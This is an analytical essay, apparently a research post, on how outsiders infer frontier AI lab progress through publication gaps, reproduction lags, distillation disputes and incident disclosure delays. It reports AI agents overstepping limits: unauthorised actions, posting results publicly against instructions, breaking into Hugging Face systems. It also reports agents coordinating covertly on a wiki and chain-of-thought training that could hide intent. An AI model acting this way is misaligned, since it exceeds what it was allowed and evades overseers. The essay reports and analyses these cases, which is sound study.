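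Microsoft could publish a comparable score because it had OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, placed MAI-2 Base roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. For other companies, he suggested measuring the error per byte of text, which removes the effect of token length. Those companies would still need to agree on test data.

Anthropic did not publish an equivalent figure. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that one appears in the unredacted version of METR's report on the company, though he has no inside information. Mowshowitz suggests a legal reason for the omission. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period" until 14 December, during which American securities law makes new disclosures risky.

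### Missing papers as a signal

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov was serving in the air force near Voronezh. Two years earlier he and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause, and he wanted to know how foreign scientists had responded. He looked through recent American and British journals at the local university library and found no papers on nuclear fission. The best-known scientists in the field had stopped publishing on it. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

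The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov was right that fission research had become secret. American physicists had begun to hold back papers on it in 1940, nearly two years before he reported the silence. Historians disagree about how much his letter to Stalin mattered, because Soviet spies in Britain had already sent information about bomb research there.

Flyorov's inference worked because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics. Scientists published around a hundred papers on it in the year after its discovery. The war had moved many physicists to other work, such as radar, which could explain a decline in papers but hardly a complete stop.

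The same reasoning is much weaker for AI labs. Suppose a lab always withholds a major breakthrough and also withholds a share $w$ of its ordinary results. When an expected paper fails to appear, the odds that the lab is hiding a breakthrough rise by a factor of $1/w$. For an observer who starts with a probability of 10%, the missing paper raises it to 69% if the lab withholds 5% of its ordinary results, but only to 11% if it withholds 90%. These shares are invented, but DeepMind's embargo and the GPT-4 report both moved the industry towards the second case.

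If a team publishes on a subject every few months and then stops while its members stay at the company, outsiders have some reason to think the subject has become commercially important, though it may have turned out to be a dead end. Legal rules can also explain a silence. Anthropic's failure to publish perplexity scores before 14 December is very weak evidence that it has something to hide, and the evidence would be somewhat stronger if the silence continued well into 2027.

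Academic mathematics may be moving in the same direction. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on the day that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on closely related equations. In remarks reproduced by Willison (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour about someone's research can now set off a huge AI-driven effort to solve the problem first. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas. If they did, outsiders could no longer assume that nobody is making progress in an area just because they hear no news of it.

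## How fast outside teams reproduce a new method

When a lab stops publishing its methods, outsiders can still try to work them out. In the best-documented case, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model, 130 days later. Before o1-preview, no lab had publicly shown a model that gained so much from reasoning at length.

### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

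OpenAI explained in its launch post for o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), that the model writes a chain of thought, a long series of intermediate steps, before it answers. Reinforcement learning had taught it to notice its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when stuck.

Two charts showed o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. Accuracy rose steadily both as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning and as it let the finished model think for longer. The scale for computing power was logarithmic and had no numbers, so rivals could see that more computing power helped but not how much OpenAI had used.

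The scores gave rivals a target. GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model, solved about 12% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 45%, and the full o1, which had not yet been released, solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised o1's score to 83%.

OpenAI printed a few complete chains of thought in the post, but users of the product saw only a summary written by a model. A rival therefore could not collect o1's reasoning in bulk by asking it questions. The company gave several reasons for hiding the rest, including competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024), published the same day, has a section on the hidden reasoning. OpenAI also left out the training algorithm, the rules for rewarding answers, the practice problems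 and the size of the model.

### From o1-preview to R1

Several teams had reasoning models of their own before the end of the year.

| Date | Event | Days since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and publishes o1's scores | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek lets the public try R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba publishes QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight model | 77 |
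| 19 December 2024 | Google DeepMind introduces Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1's parameters and training method | 130 |

DeepSeek claimed that its November preview matched o1-preview on mathematics, and users could read all of the preview's reasoning. But DeepSeek had not yet published the parameters or a paper, so outsiders could not see how the model was trained. The reproduction lag was 69 days for a model outsiders could try, if DeepSeek's claim was right, and 130 days for one they could download and study.

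In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, against 79.2% for the full o1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, R1 scores 139.9, about four points above o1-preview and three below o1. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

DeepSeek had a head start. It had published its main training algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, in a paper on a smaller mathematics model. It was also close to finishing V3, the large general model it used to build R1. A team without a strong model and a working algorithm would probably have needed longer than 130 days.

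### The published recipe

DeepSeek started with a version of V3 that had only been pretrained. It gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. For each problem, the model wrote several answers, each with its own reasoning. A simple program gave each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, plus a small reward for putting the reasoning in the requested format.

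The algorithm scores each answer against the rest of its group. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, its score, called the advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers that earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the first and last answers more likely and the other two less likely. A limit on the size of each adjustment prevents one unusual group from changing the model too much.

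If only the first answer is correct, the mean falls to 0.25 and the advantages become about +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. A rare success on a hard problem therefore has a larger effect than a routine one. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Older methods trained a second large network to predict how well the model would do on each problem, then compared the actual result with that prediction. Using the group's average instead saves a lot of memory and computing power.

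The recipe needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. If it solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ answers contains both a correct and a wrong one is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With 16 answers per problem, the chance that at least one is correct is 81% for a model that succeeds one time in ten, 15% for one time in a hundred, and under 2% for one time in a thousand. Almost all of a weak model's practice would therefore be wasted, which may be one reason the method produced such strong results in 2024 and not several years earlier.

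DeepSeek called the first result R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, although the training used no specially written worked examples. But its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand readable examples and alternated between training on examples and reinforcement learning.

The R1 paper also described two techniques that DeepSeek had tried without success: scoring each step of the reasoning separately, and searching through a tree of partial answers. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 depended on one of these techniques, so the paper spared other teams some expensive experiments.

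Within a week after the recipe for DeepSeek's R1 became public, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reported that they had reproduced its central effect in small models for less than $30, using a number puzzle. Their models were far weaker than R1, but the experiment showed that the recipe worked outside DeepSeek.

### Why a demonstration shortens the search

OpenAI's September 2024 post was useful to rivals even though it contained no instructions. When an experiment fails, researchers often cannot tell whether the idea is wrong or they have carried it out badly, and a public demonstration shows them that the idea works.

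Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that an approach can work at all. If it can, each month-long attempt has a 25% chance of success. These numbers are invented. After three failed attempts, the probability that the approach can work has fallen to

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.75^3}{0.20 \times 0.75^3 + 0.80} \approx 9.5\%$$

and a manager with few chips to spare would probably end the project. If a rival has already shown that the approach works, the three failures only mean that the team has not yet found the right version. It keeps trying, and succeeds after four months on average.

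OpenAI's post also left other teams with fewer approaches to try. It named reinforcement learning on chains of thought as the main ingredient, and its charts suggested that a team with small early gains should train for longer. Researchers who change employers can tell their new team even more.

It is hard to say how much time the demonstration saved DeepSeek. The company was already applying reinforcement learning to mathematics in February 2024 and might have built R1 without OpenAI's example, perhaps a few months later. The similar models that appeared between November and January may all have followed o1, or it may be that anyone with a good enough base model could have developed the idea independently by then.

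### The average lag of open-weight models

In a 2025 analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI measured the lag across many models by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. It calculated how many months passed between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, though Epoch's headline gives the figure as three.

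The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. OpenAI then reopened the gap with o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model released the same day as o1-preview.

Epoch AI used a different method for 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. The average lag was four months. The increase from three to four months is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because the method changed and four months is well within the earlier confidence interval.

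The R1 case shows how much the measured lag depends on the method used. Epoch's 2026 table gives o1-preview a score of 135.97 and a release date of 12 September 2024, and R1 a score of 139.86 and a date of 20 January 2025. An open-weight model had therefore passed o1-preview within 130 days. But no closed model scored higher than R1 until o1, which the table dates to 17 December 2024, so by Epoch's daily method R1 was at most 35 days behind when it came out. That lag would then have grown by a day every day until a better open model appeared.

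The pair shows how long one advance took to reproduce. The daily method is more useful to someone who wants to know what anyone can download today, because it shows how out of date the best open model is.

### Why 8 points can mean four months or six

Epoch also found that the best open model in early 2026 was on average 8 points behind the best closed one. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, that suggests a lag of

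$$\frac{8}{15} \times 12 \approx 6.4 \text{ months}$$

which is longer than the four months Epoch measured. The main reason is how Epoch treats near-ties. Every score is an estimate, so Epoch repeatedly redraws the benchmark results at random and recalculates the index. If the open model beats an earlier closed model in at least 5% of these redraws, it counts as having caught up, even if its score is lower. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months, close to the result of the division.

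Under the more generous rule, a model can in effect trail by about 3 points and still count as level, since the remaining 5 points take four months at the same pace. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. The best closed models had scored higher since Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so the strict lag was about five months. GPT-5.2 Pro, with 154.2, was the best model in the table until 5 February 2026. If K2.6 counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag falls to about two and a half months.

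An official who wants to know when open models will be at least as capable as today's closed ones should use the six-month figure. The four-month figure better estimates when the tests will no longer reliably tell the two apart.

Both figures are probably too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. Epoch can also include only models with enough public test results, and labs do not always release their best models.

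### The lag on cyber tasks

A general index can hide differences between skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared models on hacking tasks and found that the best open models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the frontier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

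The low end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The high end comes from simulated attacks on computer networks. One of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier.

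The longer lag may mean that open models are worse at sustaining a plan over many steps, but AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The open models were much cheaper to run. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, on tasks that both models always solved.

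The institute warned that its figures could not predict whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was an early test. AISI and its American counterpart examined it together, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives these results:

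| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws used to take full control of the target | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was the best open model and completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, but it scored far below the leaders. These scores are consistent with a lag of four to seven months, because the leaders had made much of their progress only three months earlier. An average lag is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap just after a large advance.

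### Copies made by distillation

An outside team can match a stronger model's scores through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. The team doesn't need to know how the developer trained the stronger model, and it can skip most of the trial and error that produced it.

When DeepSeek released R1, it reported that a model with 32 billion parameters did better when trained mostly on R1's outputs than when trained with R1's original method. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of which it had generated with R1. The 32-billion-parameter model then solved 72.6% of the AIME problems. The same starting model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

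OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of copying. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. In their replies to reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 may have included some text from such models.

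OpenAI's accusation does not cast much doubt on the R1 recipe. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, and the Berkeley group got the same effect in models that practised on a puzzle. But OpenAI's outputs could have improved V3, and reinforcement learning works better when it starts from a better model.

Anthropic made the largest documented accusation on 23 February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. More than 3.4 million of the exchanges came from Moonshot, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported Anthropic's accusation.

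Moonshot's alleged share of the exchanges is about four times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its small models, so it is large enough to matter. But an exchange may be a single short question, and the total doesn't measure how much Moonshot's models improved. The account data also come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies.

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and compared it to Anthropic's Fable 5. The following week Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 and had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded" (Business Today, *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*). Moonshot had not responded when NDTV published *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic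 To Build Powerful AI*.

Kratsios cited government information but did not publish it. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers criticised the claim for lack of evidence. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV argued that K3 was already in internal tests by April or May, before Fable was available. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, 37 days before K3. That is too little time to build a model of K3's size from scratch, but it might be enough for a final round of training on another model's answers.

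Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found independent evidence in a statistical analysis of K3's answers. The Insider reports that the model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. The text could have come from Fable, from older Claude models or from web pages where people had posted Claude's answers, so the finding supports a weaker claim than Kratsios's.

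The Decoder also cites K3's weak hacking scores as evidence that the model was trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would have seen few examples. That is plausible, but a model developed without copying could have the same weakness if its makers had not focused on hacking. The leading American models had also just improved greatly at hacking.

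A lab that distils a rival's stronger model cannot begin until it has access to that model, and it will find it hard to overtake the model by distillation alone. A short lag may therefore be weak evidence of how well the lab would do if its rivals stopped releasing their best models.

### Secret methods and computing power

Another way to judge what rivals still have to discover is to estimate how much of a model's performance comes from methods its developer keeps private. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this at MIT with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had the computing power used in training, $C$, and the share of questions it answered correctly on a broad multiple-choice exam, $y$, corrected for guessing. They fitted the equation

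$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}}$$

The term $\delta$ covers progress shared by the whole industry, $\nu$ covers whatever a developer's models have in common, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder for each model. The estimate of $\beta_c$ was 0.79, so a model that would have scored 50% should score about 69% with ten times the computing power.

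The equation also converts a developer's advantage into computing power. A developer with a given $\nu$ does as well as a typical small developer that uses $10^{\nu/0.79}$ times as much computing power. The factor is about 2.3 for DeepSeek and 60 for Microsoft. Mertens and colleagues found differences of up to 61-fold, which were largest among smaller models, but at the frontier computing power explained 80 to 90% of performance. They estimated that training computation rose about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data for the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

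OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training computation, so the study relied on an outside estimate. Epoch AI's estimate is about ten times lower than the study's figure, which would make the increase roughly 500-fold. With the study's own value of $\beta_c$, the contribution of computing power would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1 on the equation's scale, which is still most of the total improvement of 2.5. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without these uncertain estimates and found that scale remained the main factor.

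If that is right, a rival that learns a frontier lab's methods will still be behind until it has enough chips. And a lab with a secret technique but no more chips than its competitors is unlikely to stay ahead for long.

The 61-fold differences may partly reflect distillation. The study counts the use of a stronger teacher model as part of a developer's private advantage. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text generated by other models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the study's example of an efficient small model, by cutting down a larger one and distilling from it. The study's figure for Minitron's training appears to leave out the computation used to train the larger model, which would make Minitron look more efficient than it was.

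The data also end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models, including o1. With those added, the frontier depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. Epoch AI's table suggests why. GPT-4.5, released 38 days after R1, used roughly a hundred times as much training computation by Epoch's estimates but scored two points lower. The difference in scores is within the uncertainty, and R1 needs more computation for each answer because it writes long chains of thought. Even so, the method that OpenAI demonstrated with o1 was worth a very large amount of training computation. The MIT result is therefore a poor guide to how much a new method of that kind could matter.

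### Why the lag does not date private work

R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, but that gap excludes the time when OpenAI kept the method private. If Q* led to o1, the gap between the method's existence and R1's release was at least about 14 months, more than three times as long.

The private period at the other end makes the lag too long. DeepSeek had a working reasoning model by 20 November 2024, two months before it published R1, and its staff must have used that model before the public could. If $P$ is the time a lab kept its method private, $R$ is the reproduction lag and $Q$ is the time the outside team kept its own version private, the lab's real lead was

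$$P + R - Q$$

Outsiders usually know only $R$, the time between a method becoming public and an outside team reproducing it. If $R$ is four months, the lab could have used the method privately for one month or two years before making it public, so a fast reproduction is not evidence that the lab had only just discovered it.

If a lab publishes a model's results but withholds the model, as OpenAI did with its mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, outsiders have a date from which to measure reproduction time but no model to distil. If the lab keeps the results private too, outsiders have no such date, and any average reproduction time omits the advance until someone else makes it public.

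## What the signals missed, and for how long

Outsiders can test a source of information only after a secret has come out, when they know the internal dates and can check what official documents, the press and public websites showed at the time. The clearest test from 2026 involves a risk assessment that Anthropic published just as its staff started using a stronger model.

### The Risk Report and Mythos Preview

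In February 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, the first of a planned series of assessments of the catastrophic risks from its work. The company wrote that it had considered all of its models, "including those we run only internally", and called Claude Opus 4.6 its most capable model. An inventory at the end states that no internal model had capabilities beyond those of Opus 4.6, and Mythos is missing from the list of Claude models.

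The report's cover gives only the month. Readers on the forum LessWrong date the report to 24 February, when the policy behind it took effect. Anthropic's staff got the first early version of Claude Mythos Preview on the same day.

The inventory may have been accurate when Anthropic wrote it. It covers models the company was already running for users or staff, and it must have taken some time to draft. But Anthropic knew a stronger model was coming. It had seen very significant progress during training and had reviewed the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) before giving it to staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, describes "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks".

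Anthropic had also listed developments that could make the February analysis out of date. One was a new model whose reasoning was ahead of Opus 4.6's by at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace. Mythos Preview probably met that condition, so part of the analysis may already have been out of date when Anthropic published it.

### What the policy required

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February required a Risk Report to cover every publicly deployed model. The report had to cover an internal model only if Anthropic determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research met this condition automatically. If Anthropic determined between reports that a model met it, the company had 30 days to publish a discussion of the risks.

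The 30-day deadline for publishing a discussion ran from the day Anthropic decided that a model qualified, not from first internal use, and the policy set no deadline for that decision. If Anthropic had decided on 24 February that Mythos Preview qualified, the discussion would have been due by 26 March, the day the model's existence leaked. Anthropic published a discussion on 7 April, so it complied with this rule if it decided on or after 8 March that the model qualified, or if it decided that the model did not qualify.

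Anthropic's policy also required a risk discussion when the company publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Apple, Google, Microsoft and others would use Mythos Preview to secure important software, and that many of these partners had already had it for several weeks. The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic probably broke the policy by waiting, since the partners' early access was hardly less public than the wider access announced that day.

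A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that ordinary people can use the model, which they could not do even after 7 April. Others pointed out that Anthropic had cited the public-deployment rule in the system card to explain why it was publishing the discussion. The commenter suggested that this passage might be left over from when Anthropic still planned a general release.

The author reaches no firm verdict on whether Anthropic broke the 30-day rule. Anthropic had judged the risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". This was a breach if "significant" means noticeably higher than before, but not if it means high in absolute terms. Claude Opus 4.6, in an analysis that the author includes and partly disagrees with, favours the stricter reading and quotes Anthropic as admitting that it did not know how risky the model was when staff first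 got access.

The discussion under the post contains no identifiable reply from Anthropic. In October 2024 the company admitted several lapses, including a set of tests that it finished three days late. But its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), which runs to 26 May, does not mention the complaint.

Anthropic has since changed the rule. Under the July 2026 version, each Risk Report has a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. A report published on 24 February could therefore describe the company as of 25 January and omit any model that reached staff later. The new rule makes such omissions easier to recognise but also explicitly allows them. The 30-day period for an internal model still starts from Anthropic's own determination.

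The August 2026 report shows that these documents can also reveal models early. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the report's coverage date as 15 July and describes two internal models, one of which, Model 2, was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". METR's November report used the same name for a model that had finished training in July. If these are the same model, outsiders could have known about it within about two months of the end of its training. The delay of 97 to 127 days, which was counted up to METR's report, would then be too long, and only Model 3 and Model 4 would have been new to outsiders in November.

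### What an outside review could find

On 6 March, ten days after Mythos Preview entered internal use, METR began reviewing one section of the February report. It sent the finished review to Anthropic on 27 April. METR had seen private supporting material, but it was checking claims about Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the section does not apply to Mythos Preview.

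The review found problems with the evidence. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and wrote that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had first answered differently, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short. The lowest probability employees could choose was "under 50%", which is compatible with a large risk.

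METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of such automation. Outsiders have no such record for a model that only the lab's staff can use.

### A pause that was already over

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily stopped its staff from using an experimental model that could work alone for hours or days. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model had repeatedly taken actions its users had not authorised. OpenAI then built new tests and a monitoring system, retrained the model, and began restoring limited access "several weeks" before the disclosure.

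OpenAI did not say when the pause began or how long it lasted. If "several weeks" means at least three, staff had the model back by 29 June, and the disclosure lag was at least three weeks plus the length of the pause.

Outsiders already knew that the model existed, because OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. The announcement was good evidence of the model's ability but gave no hint of the trouble it was causing.

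Some evidence of that trouble was also public. During a test, the model submitted its solution to an open competition on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, although its instructions allowed it to post the result only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. Competitors were using the model's idea weeks before OpenAI explained how it had reached them.

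OpenAI presented the pause as an example of how careful, limited use can expose problems that earlier tests missed. That is a fair reading of its account. But the company published the account after its new safeguards had apparently worked, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have published one if the safeguards had failed.

### Incidents in 2026

Incidents are a harder test of the channels than model launches, because a company has no commercial reason to announce an incident. This table gives the main dates for six cases.

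| Incident | Event | The AI company finds out | Disclosure | Delay from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into the systems of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 3 to 5 days |
| An AI agent is involved in an incident at Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | unclear | 10 September, to the Australian government | 84 days |
| Claude models enter real computer systems during tests | from April | unclear | 30 July, by Anthropic | 13 to 17 weeks for the earliest |
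| Contractors use Claude models without permission | unclear | April, from an outside tip | August, by Anthropic | at least 3 months |
| A Google AI system is involved in an incident | May | unclear | about 19 September | 16 to 20 weeks |
| Agents, apparently OpenAI's, exchange messages on a German wiki | unclear | unclear | around the start of September, by Reuters | unknown |

The delay for the Medicare portal runs until the government heard about the incident, so the public's delay was probably at least as long. The delays for Google and for Anthropic's tests are ranges because their dates are known only to the month.

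The quickest disclosure came from the victim, Hugging Face, which had to protect its own users and gained nothing by waiting. Testers can also disclose incidents independently. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. When only the developer knows of an incident, the developer decides when to disclose it.

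The wiki case became public because outsiders searched for it. Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki to share answers to a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases the agents had used. He and other volunteers say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class.

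Most of these finds consist of a few posts, many lack independent confirmation, and most cannot yet be tied to any company. The original report now lists ten more websites, but by the time of the Axios article OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers behind the report, said OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately. Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid and dangerous AI progress, but admitted that even he had not expected such clear misbehaviour so soon.

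### Ignorance and silence

A company cannot disclose an incident before it knows of it. The disclosure lag of an incident therefore has two parts:

$$t_{\text{disclosed}} - t_{\text{event}} = (t_{\text{discovered}} - t_{\text{event}}) + (t_{\text{disclosed}} - t_{\text{discovered}})$$

The delay before a company discloses an event consists of the time it takes to discover the event and the time it then waits to disclose it. OpenAI decided to pause, so it knew about the pause from the start, and the whole delay was time it waited to disclose it. In the Hugging Face case, the public knew about the break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Because OpenAI didn't yet know this, that part of the delay raises doubts about its monitoring more than about its candour.

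The 84 days alone do not show whether the company in the Medicare portal case was slow to discover the problem or slow to report it. It could have discovered the problem on 9 September and told the government the next day, or discovered it on 19 June and said nothing for almost 12 weeks. A duty to report incidents can shorten only the time between discovery and reporting, unless it also pushes companies to monitor their models better.

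A company may need to close a security hole before drawing attention to it, or to find out which customers it has to warn. That is a good reason to stay silent for days or weeks, but a weaker one once the hole is closed.

Anthropic has sometimes taken a long time to notice its own problems. In its August Risk Report, it corrected its February report, which had overlooked the platforms where contractors chat with Claude to produce training data. Those platforms lacked safeguards when the February report came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had called the risk very low and now says it was low. The August report also describes contractors who used models, including Mythos Preview, without permission. An outside tip alerted Anthropic to this in April, so the company kept quiet about it for three to five months.

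A training error took longer to become public. Developers often read a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or penalises that text, the model may learn to write reasoning that merely looks harmless. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the system that scored its answers. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the error on 7 April, 61 days after releasing Opus 4.6. For at least part of that time, the company's own staff trusted the reasoning more than they should have.

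### The secrets that are still hidden

An average of known delays is usually too low, because the longest-lived secrets are the most likely to be missing from it.

Suppose labs have five secrets. Three came out after 1, 3 and 7 months, and two are still hidden after 10 and 12 months. The median for the three revealed secrets is 3 months. But the two hidden secrets have already lasted longer than any of those, so the median for all five is 7 months.

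Statisticians usually handle such data with the Kaplan–Meier method, which they also use to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a study. It estimates the share of secrets that last longer than a time $t$:

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is a time when at least one secret came out, $d_i$ is the number that came out at $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number known to have still been secret just before $t_i$.

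| Months | Secrets still hidden just before | Revealed | Estimated share still hidden afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

The median is 7 months, when the share first falls below half. The method can also use a secret that has been hidden for only a short time. If one of the two were only 2 months old, it would count among the secrets that survived the first month but not among those at risk in the third. The estimated share would then fall to 53% after 3 months and 27% after 7, so the median would still be 7 months.

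Outsiders cannot make this correction for frontier labs because they do not know how many secrets are still hidden. If the example had no hidden secrets, the median would be 3 months. If it had four, each more than 7 months old, over half of all the secrets would have stayed hidden longer than any of the revealed ones, and the median would have no known upper limit. The method also assumes that hidden secrets are no harder to uncover than others of the same age, which is doubtful because labs presumably guard their most valuable secrets best.

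The same bias can create a false trend. Suppose half of all incidents become public after one month and half after six. For incidents that happened a year ago, the known delays average 3.5 months. For incidents from three months ago, outsiders know only the quick half, and the average is 1 month. Disclosure would seem to have become more than three times as fast, although nothing had changed. A list of 2026 incidents compiled in December 2026 has this problem, because it cannot include delays of a year or more.

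Greater openness can raise the average known delay. OpenAI has promised a framework for disclosing events like the one on the German wiki. If the company publishes a batch of old incidents under it, their long delays will increase the average.

Sometimes outsiders can estimate how much they have missed. If two groups search independently for websites that agents have used, finding $a$ and $b$ sites with $c$ in common, the total is roughly

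$$\frac{a \times b}{c}$$

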